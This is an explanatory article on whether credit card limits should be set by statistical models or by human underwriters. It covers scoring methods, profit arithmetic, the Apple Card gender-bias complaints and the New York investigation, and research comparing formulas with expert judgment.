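# Human Review of Algorithmic Credit Limit Decisions

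## How credit limits are set and where people take part

A credit limit is the most a customer may owe at one time on a credit card or other revolving account, which lets the customer borrow, repay and borrow again. The card issuer, usually a bank, sets the limit when it opens the account and can change it later. Large issuers leave most of this work to statistical models. A model uses what the issuer knows about a customer to produce a score, and fixed rules then use the score to determine whether to approve the customer and for how much. When the result takes effect before a person has judged the case, as it usually does, it is an automated primary decision. An issuer could instead treat the score as an advisory output, which a person weighs with other evidence before deciding.

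Much of automation's appeal comes from the volume of decisions. Eight large US issuers received more than 150 million card applications in 2024, according to *The Consumer Credit Card Market* (2025), a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau report to Congress. That is roughly 410,000 a day, not counting later decisions to raise or cut limits on open accounts.

### From application to first limit

Most people who apply for a general purpose card now do so on a phone. The issuer must first establish that the applicant exists and is the person named on the form. The FDIC's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2024), a guide for US bank examiners, mentions checks on names, addresses and Social Security numbers, and searches for duplicate applications. Fraud is harder to catch at this stage than later because the issuer has no record of the customer's normal spending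 for comparison. Consumers sent the Federal Trade Commission 458,538 reports of card-related identity theft in 2024, and by the CFPB's count 406,110 of them concerned newly opened accounts.

The issuer then pulls a file from a credit bureau, a company that collects borrowing records from many lenders. The file usually comes with a bureau score between 300 and 850, where a higher score means lower risk. *Credit Card Lending*, a handbook from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, lists the score's factors as past payment performance, current debt, the length of the credit history, recent searches for new credit, and the types of credit available. The list does not include general economic conditions. The issuer also considers the application itself, especially the applicant's income. Applicants often state their own income, though an issuer may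 also take it from its other records on the customer or estimate it with a model.

A model uses these inputs to produce a default score, which ranks applicants by the chance that they will stop paying. Lenders typically define default as a payment more than 60 or 90 days late within a window of six months to two years. The issuer sets a cutoff based on the losses it is willing to bear, and many issuers automatically approve high scores and reject low ones. In 2024, the large issuers in the CFPB's data approved 41% of applications for general purpose cards. The approval rate was 84% for applicants with the best ("superprime") scores, 31% for near-prime applicants, and 13% for subprime applicants.

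Most issuers check affordability last. US rules require issuers to consider whether the customer could make the minimum monthly payment, given income or assets and existing debts. This is a modest test. A common minimum is 1% of the balance plus interest and fees. On a fully used $6,000 limit, at the 27.5% average rate on new cards in 2024, that comes to about $200 a month, far less than it would take to pay off the balance within a year.

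The issuer then sets the credit limit. According to the FDIC, issuers usually try to assign the highest limit they can justify, commonly based on some combination of bureau score and income. The average limit on a new general purpose card was slightly above $6,000 in 2024. Superprime customers received about $12,000 and near-prime customers about $2,500.

### Later increases and cuts

When an issuer approves an applicant, it also decides how much credit to extend. The amount matters because the same person can be a sound risk at $1,000 and a poor one at $10,000. The issuer can revise this limit as it learns more about the customer. On the day of the application, it has a score, a credit report and a stated income. Six months later, it also has a record of what the customer buys, how much of the balance the customer pays off, and when. Issuers feed this record into behavioral scores, which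 predict default from the customer's behavior on the account, and into line management models, which forecast how a different limit would change risk and revenue.

Many lenders deliberately give riskier customers low credit limits at first and raise them later. Bord, Kovacs and Moran (2025), in *Automated Credit Limit Increases and Consumer Welfare*, call this "low and grow". Their account records, which large banks file with the Federal Reserve, cover more than 70% of US card balances. The average limit on subprime cards in these records was $700 at opening and $2,700 five years later. Part of that growth reflects which accounts stayed open. Among subprime cards still open at the end of the data, the average rose from $1,300 to $2,300. About 55% of subprime accounts had at least one increase within six months of opening.

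Analysts at card lenders told Bord and colleagues that lenders usually pick the accounts that should get an increase, then choose its size. Fulford and Stavins (2024), in *Income and the CARD Act's Ability-to-pay Rule*, found that the direction and size of a cardholder's income updates hardly mattered for later changes in the limit, while a rising credit score made an increase more likely.

In a given quarter, issuers raise the limit on about 4% of active cards and lower it on 0.5%. Decreases outnumbered increases only in the second quarter of 2020, at the start of the pandemic. An issuer may cut a limit because the customer's payment record or credit bureau file has worsened, or simply to reduce its exposure to unused credit. It generally won't cut the limit below what the customer already owes, though it may freeze the limit at that level.

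The limit also changes the behavior the model is meant to predict. *More Credit, More Debt* (Bord, Kovacs and Moran, 2026) reports that the debt customers carried from month to month rose by about 30% of the increase in their limit, and that it rose even among people who had been nowhere near their old limit. A limit model therefore has to forecast how borrowers will respond to the bank's own decision, unlike a default score, which treats the borrower as fixed.

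### The arithmetic of a limit

A simple formula for the yearly profit that a lender can expect from a limit is:

Expected profit = (1 − p) × m × B − p × E × L

Here p is the probability of default during the year, m the interest margin (the rate the customer pays minus the lender's cost of funds), B the ordinary balance on which the customer pays interest, E the balance at the time of default, and L the share of that balance the lender never recovers. The formula counts the margin only from customers who do not default, and leaves out fees, merchant charges and running costs.

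In this example, an invented customer has $1,000 of credit limit. In normal times the customer owes 30% of the limit, or $300, and the bank earns a 15% margin on that balance, or $45 in a year without default. People in financial trouble draw on their remaining credit, so the balance at default is 90% of the limit, or $900, and the bank loses 85% of it, or $765. The table shows the result for several default probabilities.

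| Probability of default | Expected margin | Expected loss | Expected profit per $1,000 of limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | $43.20 | $30.60 | $12.60 |
| 5% | $42.75 | $38.25 | $4.50 |
| 6% | $42.30 | $45.90 | −$3.60 |

The break-even default probability is just under 5.6%. If the model estimates 4% for a customer whose true probability is 6%, the bank offers credit on which it should expect to lose money. The opposite error leads it to turn away a profitable customer. Two percentage points is a small error for a forecast about one person's next year. Profit is about as sensitive to revenue. If the ordinary balance falls from 30% of the limit to 23%, the average US utilization in 2023, the profit at a 4% default probability falls from $12.60 to about $2.50. The formula favors revolvers, the customers who carry a balance from month to month, because customers who repay in full every month generate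 no interest.

If every share is held constant, profit per $1,000 never changes, so the formula would recommend either no credit or as much as the rules allow. In reality, a larger limit changes both the balance and the risk, and at some point another $1,000 no longer adds to expected profit. *Calculating optimal limits for transacting credit card customers* (2015) finds that point by writing expected profit as a function of the limit, including the lender's cost of funding the whole limit whether or not the customer uses it, and solving for the limit at which the slope is zero.

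Banks choose their rules for setting credit limits through experiment and simulation. The traditional method is "champion/challenger" testing, in which the issuer tries a new rule on a small part of the portfolio and compares it with the existing one for some months. HSBC UK replaced slow rounds of this testing with software from FICO, the American credit scoring company. According to FICO's *How HSBC UK Grew Credit Card Spend 15% Without Increasing Risk*, a vendor's account of its own product, eight models forecast how customers' spending, revenue and losses would respond to different offers, and the bank ran about 40 scenarios before choosing a strategy.

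### Three types of model

A scorecard is a table that gives points for each fact about an applicant, depending on which band the fact falls into. The points add up to the score. A hypothetical scorecard might give 35 points for a credit history of more than ten years and only 10 for one of less than two years. Developers often derive the points by logistic regression, a method that gives each variable one weight so that the weighted sum tracks the odds of default. The OCC describes scorecards as the most common scoring model in card lending. Banks often build several, such as one for people with little credit history and others for people with past delinquencies. Anyone who has the table can recompute a score by hand and see which fact lost the applicant the most points.

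Gradient-boosted trees also start from a simple model, the decision tree, which sorts applicants through yes-or-no tests, such as whether they use more than 80% of their existing credit, and assigns a risk to each resulting group. Boosting builds hundreds of small trees in sequence, fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up the results. The effect of one fact can then depend on others without a developer having to specify how. For example, heavy use of existing credit may raise the estimated risk much more for someone who opened three accounts last month than for someone with a clean twenty-year record. *Automating Credit Card Limit Adjustments Using Machine Learning* (2025) proposes such trees, along with neural networks, for Venezolano de Crédito, a Venezuelan bank whose committees had adjusted limits by hand. The proposal also accounts for what each kind of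 mistake costs the bank, which seems sensible given the table above.

A neural network passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums, with a simple nonlinear step after each, and training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit past cases. Large networks have millions of weights and can work on data that hasn't first been summarized in columns like "number of late payments". Nubank, a digital bank that began in Brazil, built nuFormer, a model that processes customers' raw transactions using the same transformer design as AI language models. In June, Nubank (2026) said the model was live in its largest credit segment in Brazil and would be extended to personal loans, Mexico and Colombia. The bank had already told investors that AI helped it raise some customers' card limits (Bloomberg Government, *Nubank Says AI Helped the Firm Boost Clients' Credit-Card Limits*, 2025).

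### Secrecy and complexity

People who call these models opaque can mean two quite different things, and the remedies differ too.

Lenders can choose not to disclose how their models work. Even with confidential regulatory data, Bord and colleagues could not see the banks' algorithms and had to infer the rules from who received increases. Customers have less information. In a 2025 survey of 2,199 cardholders, reported in PYMNTS's *63% of Cardholders Don't Understand Credit Limit Decisions*, nearly two-thirds had little or no understanding of how issuers decide on a request for a higher limit. A third of cardholders, and close to 60% of subprime borrowers, thought that at least one decision in the past three years had been unfair.

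A model can be too complex to understand even when it is fully disclosed. A bank's own analysts can see every weight of a neural network and still be unable to explain in ordinary terms why one applicant got $2,000 and another $5,000. The OCC lists this "black-box nature" among the risks that banks must manage when they use AI. A scorecard, by contrast, can be kept secret from the public and still be clear to the employee who works with it.

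Complexity is a more serious obstacle to human review than secrecy, because the bank can give its reviewers access to confidential details about the model whenever it likes. But a reviewer who cannot find out what a score is based on cannot tell whether it already accounts for the information in front of them, such as a letter explaining a gap in income. The same problem affects the adverse action notice, the statement of reasons that US law requires when a lender refuses credit or worsens its terms.

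### Where a person can stand

People can enter the process at several points, and "human oversight" can refer to nearly any of them.

| Role | When the person looks at a case | Who settles the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | Never | The automated system |
| Monitor (human-on-the-loop) | When something in the overall results looks wrong | The system, unless the monitor intervenes |
| Reviewer of referred cases | When a rule or a borderline score sends the case over | The reviewer for those cases, the system for the rest |
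| Approver of every case (human-in-the-loop) | After the model's output, before it takes effect | The approver, by accepting or changing the output |
| Decision-maker who consults the model | From the start, with the score as one item in the file | The decision-maker |
| Appeal handler | After a customer contests the outcome | The system at first, then the handler |

A lender can combine these roles. According to the OCC, most large retail credit operations let the system handle clear cases and send a "gray zone" of borderline scores to underwriters, the staff who assess credit risk. Sending a case from the automated route to a person is called a referral. Major card issuers refer a small share of cases. Small banks with few applications tend to have a person decide, using the score as one input, so the advisory arrangement is already ordinary practice among them.

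An override occurs when a reviewer departs from the model's recommendation. Approving someone below the cutoff is a low-side override, and declining someone above it is a high-side override. The FDIC groups overrides by reason. The reviewer may know something the score left out, the bank may have a special policy for that type of application, or the reviewer may simply trust their own judgment over the model's. The main argument for human review is that reviewers can know things the score left out, particularly soft information, which is hard to put into data fields, such as the reason for a gap in income.

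Bank staff also monitor the model as a whole. Usually every month or quarter, they compare current applicants with the population developers used to build the model and check whether defaults are running as predicted. Monitors need both the power and the practical means to stop the system. HSBC UK's managers had both when the pandemic arrived, and they paused the bank's program of limit increases, reworked it, and restarted it in February 2022.

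No credit limit takes effect without a person when someone approves every case or when someone makes the decision after consulting the model. An approver starts from the model's answer and needs a reason to change it, while a decision-maker starts from the borrower's file and must work out an amount, using the score as part of the evidence. If an approver accepts every output, the primary decision is in effect automated again.

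Appeals come only from customers who know about a decision and dislike it. A customer whom the issuer refused may ask for a person to review the decision, but hardly anyone contests an increase they didn't request. Most increases in the United States are unrequested, so a lender that relies on appeals for its human judgment will seldom hear about limits it has set too high.

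## The case for using the algorithm as an adviser

The advisory position calls for an employee to set every credit limit, treating the model's score as one piece of evidence. This involves a person before the limit takes effect, whereas an appeal brings one in afterward.

Few organizations ask for the algorithm to be only an adviser, and the three proposals described here would all let the model decide first. The National Consumer Law Center (2026), which represents low-income consumers, urged a US House committee to consider making lenders disclose when they use an AI model in an adverse decision, give the specific reasons, and let the customer dispute the result. Consumer Reports (2024) called for a right to contest decisions driven by AI. Norwood (2026), presenting recommendations from Finance Watch, a European group that campaigns on financial regulation, called for a consumer right to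 human review on request.

Hong Kong's banking regulator, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), came closer to the full advisory position. Its circular *Consumer Protection in respect of Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) told banks to keep a "human-in-the-loop" during the early stage of any customer-facing use of generative AI, so that a person retains control of the decision and checks that the output is accurate. The regulator had chatbots and automated investment advice in mind, and it worried that such systems make things up. Its *Consumer Protection in the Use of Alternative Data* (2026), which covers credit assessment, asked for highly interpretable models, decisions that banks can explain to customers, and tests for bias, but not for a person in each decision. Most of the arguments for the full advisory position therefore come from people who draw milder conclusions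 from them.

### The premises

The argument starts from the premise that a lender does not know where an untested model goes wrong. The output doesn't help, since a score of 612 looks equally precise whether or not anyone has checked it. The National Consumer Law Center warns of "black boxes" that may be unvalidated despite their "veneer of objectivity and certainty". Validation also takes time because defaults take months to appear, so a model that goes live in January has produced few outcomes by the summer. Consumer Reports quoted Adam Rust of the Consumer Federation of America as saying that too many applicants would suffer if regulators chose to "wait to see what trouble emerges from black boxes". However, Rust wanted clear rules for lenders, which is a different remedy from human review of each decision. The premise also weakens as a model builds a record, so it supports a probationary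 period, like the HKMA's "early stage", better than a permanent advisory role.

A model also repeats its mistakes. Suppose 100,000 customers each have a 6% chance of default. If many underwriters misjudge them by about two percentage points each, independently and in random directions, the errors nearly cancel, and the average estimate will typically miss by about 2/√100,000, or 0.006 of a point. If one model estimates 4% for everyone, the average is off by the full two points. With $6,000 limits and the profit figures worked out earlier, the bank would expect to earn about $7.6 million a year from these customers when it should expect to lose about $2.2 million. An error in the other direction would leave all 100,000 with too little credit, with no chance that a different underwriter would judge some of them more accurately.

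Real underwriters are less independent than this, because they share manuals, training and prejudices. Still, automated errors can affect a very large number of people. The National Consumer Law Center cites a 2022 CFPB order requiring Wells Fargo to pay $160 million to more than a million people for improperly freezing or closing their bank accounts between 2011 and 2016. The bank had suspected fraudulent deposits, largely because of an automated detection system. The case concerned deposit accounts, so it does not show how often credit limit models make mistakes.

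A lender could respond to both worries with more testing, or with a second model to check the first, so the case for an advisory role needs further reasons to involve a person. One is that employees have trouble explaining or correcting a decision they did not make. An underwriter who set a limit at $2,000 can say what held it down and what evidence would change it, while an agent who sees only the final number can do little more than repeat it. Finance Watch argues that black-box outputs make human intervention "impractical, if not impossible". That is a strong argument against letting such a model decide, but it also counts against using the model as an adviser, since an underwriter cannot weigh a score they do not understand. Anyone who makes this argument must also insist on a model whose reasons the staff can follow.

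Then there are the facts that the data lack. A model may see a six-month gap in income, while an underwriter can call the customer and ask about it. Imagine a group of applicants with such a gap, for whom the model correctly estimates an average default probability of 6%. Half were on parental leave, have returned to their jobs, and have a true probability of 3%. The other half lost work they haven't replaced, and their probability is 9%. The earlier profit formula gives these results:

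| What the lender knows | Probability of default | Expected profit per $1,000 of limit |
|---|---|---|
| Only that there was a gap | 6% | −$3.60 |
| The customer has returned to work | 3% | $20.70 |
| The customer has not replaced the lost work | 9% | −$27.90 |

A lender that knows only the average would refuse everyone, but it could lend profitably to half the group if it learned each customer's reason. The model made no error in this example, but it lacked a fact that more accurate arithmetic on the same data would not have supplied. The gain is small, about $52 a year on a $2,500 limit, before subtracting the cost of the call. It also depends on customers telling the truth and reviewers judging their answers well. Researchers have studied separately how well reviewers do this.

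The last premise is that somebody has to answer for the decision. Regulators and consumer groups agree, though they usually place the responsibility with the company. The HKMA holds a bank's board and senior management accountable for every decision based on alternative data, such as utility payments or social media activity. The National Consumer Law Center opposes any "safe harbor" that would shield lenders from liability because they used AI. Both approaches are compatible with automated decisions. Using the algorithm as an adviser adds a person who knows the file and has the authority to change the result. This helps only if that person has real control, because a reviewer who signs off on hundreds of outputs a day mostly serves as someone to blame.

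### The Apple Card complaints

Advocates of human review often cite the Apple Card, which Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs launched in August 2019. It was the first credit card for either company. Goldman set the credit policy, made the lending decisions and ran customer service, while Apple designed the interface customers used to manage their accounts. Applicants could start using the card within minutes, which left little time for anyone to review an application. According to CFPB (2024), the companies' agreement set a target launch date of March 1, 2019, and encouraged an earlier launch by giving Apple a right to seek $25 million.

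On November 7, 2019, David Heinemeier Hansson, the software developer who created the web framework Ruby on Rails, complained on Twitter that the Apple Card was sexist. Goldman had given him 20 times the credit limit of his wife, Jamie. The couple filed joint tax returns and lived in a community property state, where spouses generally share ownership of what they acquire during the marriage. He also said her credit score was higher than his.

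Much of his anger was about the response the couple got when they asked about it. *Apple Card algorithm sparks gender bias allegations against Goldman Sachs* (Telford, 2019) reports that their efforts led to a formal internal complaint and that representatives repeatedly denied discrimination by pointing to the algorithm. "Nobody is authorized to discuss the credit assessment process," he wrote in a post quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Apple gets in trouble over the 'sexism' of its new Apple Card* (2019). The bank's answer, as he summarized it, was to check again in six months.

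A few days later, his wife, Jamie Heinemeier Hansson (2019), gave her own account in *About the Apple Card*. She recalled representatives telling her "It's just the algorithm" and "It's just your credit score." She had used credit in the United States for far longer than her husband, had never paid late, had no debts, and shared all her financial accounts with him. She wrote that she was a millionaire, though her tax returns listed her as a homemaker. She said the representatives did not want to hear any of this and that there was "no way to make my case".

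By then Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak had reported that his limit was ten times that of his wife, Janet Hill, even though the couple had no separate accounts or assets. "Hard to get to a human for a correction though," he added. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, noted that Hill's limit would not have covered a plane ticket.

Goldman replied on November 10 that it assessed each applicant individually, that two members of a family could therefore receive very different decisions, and that it did not base decisions on "factors like gender". The next day Carey Halio, who ran its retail bank, wrote in a statement carried by MacRumors (2019) that the bank did not know applicants' gender or marital status and that a third party had helped it review the process for unintended bias. Halio added that the bank would re-evaluate limits for customers who thought their limits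 were too low, using more information if necessary. In Fox Business' *Warren slams Goldman's response to Apple Card gender bias accusations*, Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that this offer left each woman to call the bank and sort out a possible injustice by an unknown algorithm. Warren wanted Goldman to disclose details of the algorithm or withdraw it.

The public evidence of sexism was thin at this point. A Reuters report in Japan Today noted that David Heinemeier Hansson had disclosed no specific income figures for either spouse. *The Apple Card’s Algorithm Goes Both Ways on Women’s Credit Limits* (Wieczner and Morris, 2019) describes a couple with the opposite result. Jen Wieczner had a $20,000 limit and her husband received $7,500, although their credit scores were nearly identical and neither had any debt. One couple proves very little either way, so someone had to examine all the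 applications to find a pattern.

### What the New York investigation found

The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated the Apple Card and published the results in its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021). Its staff read several thousand pages of records, interviewed witnesses and applicants who had complained, and analyzed data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants who applied between the card's launch and the first complaints.

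The department looked for two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating applicants differently because of a protected trait such as sex. Investigators found no policy of giving women lower limits and no evidence that the bank intentionally judged them by a different standard. Disparate impact means that a neutral rule harms a protected group more than others and lacks sufficient justification. To look for it, the department used regression, which estimates how an outcome varies with one factor while holding others constant. A simple version for credit limits would be:

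Limit = a + b × W + c × X + error

Here W is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, and X stands for credit characteristics such as score, income and debt. The coefficient b is the average gap between women and men with the same credit characteristics. A large negative b would be a warning sign. The department concluded that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and found no violation of fair lending law.

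The size of the dataset makes this much better evidence than a Twitter thread, but outsiders cannot check it closely because the department did not publish the coefficients, the list of characteristics it held constant, or its method for identifying women among applicants whose gender the bank said it did not know. The regression may also show no gap when a wife has a thin credit record because the mortgage and the main cards are in her husband's name, since it compares her with men whose records are equally thin. The department acknowledged that even lawful credit scoring "can reflect and perpetuate societal inequality".

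Thin records of this kind explained many of the differences between spouses. Goldman, like other card issuers, assessed each person's own credit history, although many complainants believed that couples who shared their finances were entitled to the same terms. The department typically found that the spouses had different credit scores and different credit records. One spouse might be on the mortgage while the other was not, or have several cards and a line of credit while the other had a single card. Halio had said that in "many cases" a surprisingly low limit went to someone whose existing cards were supplementary cards on a spouse's account. Lenders may give such cards less weight because the person who uses one generally isn't liable for the debt. The Apple Card application let people count a spouse's income as their own, but not a spouse's credit history. The card did not allow additional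 users at the time, so each spouse had to apply alone.

The department criticized Goldman's customer service and how it explained its decisions. When the department asked about the people who had complained to it, the bank identified the factors in every case, including credit score, debt, income, use of existing credit and missed payments. At least some people at the bank could therefore explain the model's decisions, but the customers had not received those explanations. The department noted that US law required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit but not for the size of a limit.

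The six-month wait for appeals made this worse. Goldman raised both women's limits to match their husbands' within days of the complaints and dropped the waiting period. In the department's view, this showed that the bank could have reviewed limits sooner. The department also blamed the rush to launch, saying the bank "seemed unprepared" for the chance that a complex model making instant decisions would surprise people. It concluded that customers would have felt more fairly treated under a more nimble review policy.

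Goldman and Apple later explained the lending factors on the card's website and created a program that gave some rejected applicants steps toward approval. More than 70,000 people had enrolled by March 2021, and nearly 5,000 had received a card. The customer service problems extended beyond credit limits. Fortune (2024) reported that in October 2024 the CFPB ordered the two companies to pay $89 million for mishandling transaction disputes and making misleading statements about interest-free payment plans. The agency said they had launched the card despite warnings that the dispute system was not ready.

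### How far the case supports the premises

The Apple Card case is good evidence that customers need someone who can explain a credit limit and change it. The agents they reached could do neither, even though the reasons existed elsewhere in the bank. An appeal handler with access to those reasons and the authority to change limits would have answered most of the complaints. The case does not show that a person should have set the initial limits, and the department did not recommend that.

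This case is weaker evidence that people find facts the model lacks. Jamie Heinemeier Hansson could have told a reviewer about some, such as her wealth and the couple's shared accounts, though her clean payment record would normally have been in her credit file. According to the New York State Department of Financial Services, Goldman raised the two women's limits after looking at the credit files again, and the department's account doesn't indicate that a reviewer learned anything new. Jamie Heinemeier Hansson recalled that the manager who promised the increase mentioned the tweets and gave no real explanation. The increase looks more like a response to publicity than a better judgment of risk, and a customer without a famous spouse could not have counted on the same response.

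The department also warns about human judgment in its report. Before Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in the 1970s, professional credit managers relied on "judgment" and "intuition", which often included false assumptions about women's ability to manage money. Women typically needed a man to co-sign. Lenders adopted statistical scoring partly to remove such biases. In the year before the report, the department examined other lenders and found staff with "excessive discretion" in evaluating loan applications. An underwriter who is free to consider a customer's circumstances also has more room to act on prejudice.

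The investigation barely addressed the premise about unknown errors. It tested whether the bank treated women and men alike, which a model can do while misjudging both. Nobody published figures on whether the low limits matched the borrowers' real risk. A smaller episode in the report is more informative. For some months after the launch, Goldman gave some applicants with little or no credit history a second chance if they agreed to share their Apple device purchase history. It capped their limits at $2,500 and ended the program when it concluded that the data did not make its decisions more accurate. This was a sensible way to test a new input, and it relied on a small limit and a comparison of results rather than on a person's approval of each case.

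Halio's "many cases" show one policy repeatedly producing the same surprise. Whether the policy was mistaken depends on how often people with only supplementary cards fail to repay, which cannot be determined from the public record. Human underwriters following the same policy manual might well have set the same low limits.

The law already made financial companies responsible for their algorithms. Linda Lacewell, who led the department, said at the outset that they must ensure their algorithms do not discriminate, even unintentionally. Customers had trouble finding an employee who would exercise that responsibility, because Apple sent questions to Goldman and the agents cited the algorithm. Apple later told cardholders to request an increase by text message and promised an emailed explanation if Goldman declined. Goldman would not consider requests for a specific amount.

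## The case for letting the algorithm decide

A lender could fix most of what went wrong with the Apple Card by improving appeals, while still letting its model set every initial limit. People who defend automation disagree about how far it should go. Under full automation, the model decides every ordinary case, while people build it, monitor it and hear appeals. Under referral, the model decides the clear cases, and a person decides those where the model is uncertain or a mistake would be especially serious. The case for either approach applies only if the lender has tested the model and measured its errors.

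### Formulas against experts

Some of the oldest evidence for full automation comes from predicting how prisoners will do on parole. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored 3,000 Illinois parolees by counting how many of 21 factors, such as the type of crime and the number of earlier offenses, favored each one. Three prison psychiatrists made their own predictions. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, report that the psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole and much worse at predicting who would fail. The psychiatrists also left many cases undecided, while the count produced a prediction for every parolee.

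Paul Meehl, an American psychologist, made such comparisons famous with a 1954 book that reviewed about 20 of them. By his later reckoning, the statistical method had done at least as well as the experts every time. Grove and Meehl later reviewed 136 studies on topics from psychiatric diagnosis to job performance and bankruptcy of firms. They called a study a tie unless one method led by roughly the difference between 50% and 60% correct predictions. The formula was more accurate in 64 studies, the experts were more accurate in 8, and the other 64 were roughly ties. The experts' training and experience made little difference to the results.

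In most of these studies, the experts had all the information the formula used, and more, like an underwriter who reads the file and then calls the customer. In one from 1943, college counselors predicted students' grades after interviewing them. They also had personality tests and an eight-page questionnaire. An equation that used only an aptitude score and high school grades was as accurate as the counselors for women and more accurate for men.

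Meehl accepted that a person may know something that should overrule a formula. In his example, a man who regularly goes to the movies probably won't go this week if he has just broken his leg. But Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl argued in *Science* in 1989 that experts find too many such exceptions, so their mistaken corrections outnumber the good ones. A reviewer may correctly overrule the algorithm for a customer on parental leave, then wrongly overrule it for the next five customers with a persuasive story.

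People often reply that a lender can use both an algorithm and human judgment. Grove and Meehl answer that the two often disagree about the same person, and a dental school cannot both admit and reject an applicant. Their argument is weaker for credit limits, because a bank could set a limit halfway between a model's $2,000 and an underwriter's $5,000. But a bank that always did this would be following another formula, with the underwriter's figure as an input.

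This research gives good reason to put little weight on an underwriter's confidence, but it doesn't settle how to set a credit limit. Raising a limit changes how much the customer borrows, a complication that parole forecasts don't have. An experiment on auto loans is more relevant. The forecasting studies also favor simple formulas. Weighted sums like those in a scorecard did best, so the studies don't support using a neural network that the bank's own staff cannot follow.

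### Errors that a lender can correct

The errors of many underwriters tend to cancel on average, but the bank decides one customer at a time, so each error still affects the customer it was made on. This weakens the argument for the advisory position that a single model is worse because it repeats its mistake for everyone.

In a hypothetical pool of 100,000 applicants for a $6,000 limit, half are sound, with a 4% chance of default, and half are risky, with a 7% chance. Under the profit formula used earlier, a sound customer earns the bank an expected $75.60 a year and a risky one costs it $70.20. The bank approves anyone whose estimated chance of default is below the break-even point of just under 5.6%.

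| Who estimates the risk | Estimate for sound customers | Estimate for risky customers | Customers approved | Expected yearly profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A judge who is always right | 4% | 7% | 50,000 sound | $3.78 million |
| Underwriters who are two points too high or too low at random | 2% or 6% | 5% or 9% | 25,000 sound, 25,000 risky | $135,000 |
| A model that is two points too low for everyone | 2% | 5% | All 100,000 | $270,000 |

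The underwriters' average estimate is exactly right, yet their bank earns almost nothing, and a bank using the model does about as badly. In both cases the bank eventually notices that 5.5% of its borrowers default, although their estimates averaged 3.5%. If it then adds two points to every estimate, it earns the full $3.78 million from the next group of applicants with the model, but only $1.89 million with the underwriters, because they still turn away half the sound customers.

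The example makes the model look better than a real one in one respect, because real models rarely err by the same amount for everyone. An error confined to one group is harder to spot. Also, a model that was two points too high would approve nobody, so the bank would have no repayments to reveal the mistake.

A consistent model is also easier to audit than an underwriter. An examiner can rerun last year's applications through the model, changing one fact at a time to see which limits move, which is impossible with an underwriter's past decisions. This requires the bank to have kept the model and its inputs, and many banks keep poor track of their models.

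### Cost, speed and access

An essay in the newsletter Fintech Takes, sponsored by the credit data company Spinwheel, argues that lenders removed people from most consumer credit decisions decades ago because the profit on each loan was too small to cover the cost of their time. As a rough estimate, if a review takes ten minutes and an underwriter costs $40 an hour, each review costs $6.67. Reviewing all 150 million applications that eight large US issuers received in 2024 would cost about $1 billion and require about 14,000 full-time staff.

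Eight large banks can afford a billion dollars, but the cost falls unevenly. At a 4% default probability, the formula gives an expected profit of about $76 a year on a $6,000 limit and under $9 on a $700 limit, the average opening limit on subprime cards. Issuers approve 13% of subprime applicants, so they would spend about $51 on reviews for each subprime account they opened. Requiring a person to judge every case would therefore be hardest on the small first limits that let people build a credit record. Lenders might respond by charging more for these accounts or not offering them.

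Grove and Meehl cite Meehl's earlier calculation that a case conference at a US veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. Where the two methods are equally accurate, that cost difference is enough to favor the formula.

Speed matters too, since someone applying on a phone may want to use the card the same day. But Fintech Takes points out that some of the savings come from shifting work to customers, who now photograph their licenses, upload pay stubs and verify their identity again with each new lender.

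Automation could also widen access to credit by using more data. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, made this case in a July speech, *Responsible innovation and financial inclusion* (Bowman, 2026), giving the example of people who have a poor credit history or none but enough cash flow to repay a loan. An underwriter could consult the same data, so this is mainly an argument for better models. It supports automation only where a human review would cost more than the account could earn.

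Cheaper software also weakens the advisory position's argument about missing facts. Fintech Takes predicts that AI agents will make phone calls that lenders could not afford, such as asking an employer whether an applicant still works there. Even if a person gathers the facts, that person need not make the decision. Grove and Meehl distinguish collecting facts from combining them, and a formula can include a nurse's note or a clinician's rating. By the same reasoning, an employee could record that a customer has returned from parental leave and let the model set the limit. That works only if the model has a field for the fact and enough past cases to estimate how much weight to give it.

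### What people do with discretion

A scorecard gives the branch manager's cousin the same points as any other applicant with the same record. An underwriter with discretion can help a friend, or refuse someone because of an accent or a neighborhood, and explain either decision as a matter of judgment. Credit managers had this kind of discretion when they made women find a male co-signer.

*Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) includes accounts of milder versions in Germany. A business customer advisor described colleagues who turned down a sound applicant because another firm in the same sector had once defaulted. A financial researcher recalled a lender's representative saying that the bank would refuse even a consumer loan that looked good on paper if an employee had a bad gut feeling about it. Such a feeling may reflect years of experience, but the bank has no way to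 check it and the applicant has no way to respond.

These anecdotes aren't evidence of how often discretion does harm, but other researchers have tried to measure this. A fixed rule can also be unfair, because a model can learn discrimination from past decisions. Defenders of automation claim only that a lender can test one rule on every applicant and change it in an afternoon, while retraining hundreds of underwriters takes longer and may not work.

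### Sending the hard cases to a person

A bank can accept most of this argument and still refer the last few percent of cases to human reviewers. If a phone call could shift the estimate of a customer's risk by three percentage points in either direction, it could change the decision only for customers within three points of the break-even risk. The bank would still approve a customer at 1% and decline one at 15%, so it should spend its reviewers' time on the customers near break-even. It should also refer very large limits, because the same misjudgment costs ten times as much at $50,000 as at $5,000.

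Employees who review fewer cases can take more care with each. Fintech Takes suggests keeping employees for the roughly 5% of decisions where the rulebook doesn't apply, but gives no source for that figure. For the eight issuers, 5% would be 7.5 million cases a year. Spending thirty minutes on each would cost about $150 million, far less than spending ten minutes on every application.

Near the break-even point, the bank expects to gain or lose almost nothing whether it approves or refuses a customer, so a reviewer who reaches a different view from the same data adds very little. Referral is valuable when it brings in new information. A bank that sends borderline files to underwriters without giving them time to call anyone is mostly paying for a second opinion on the same data.

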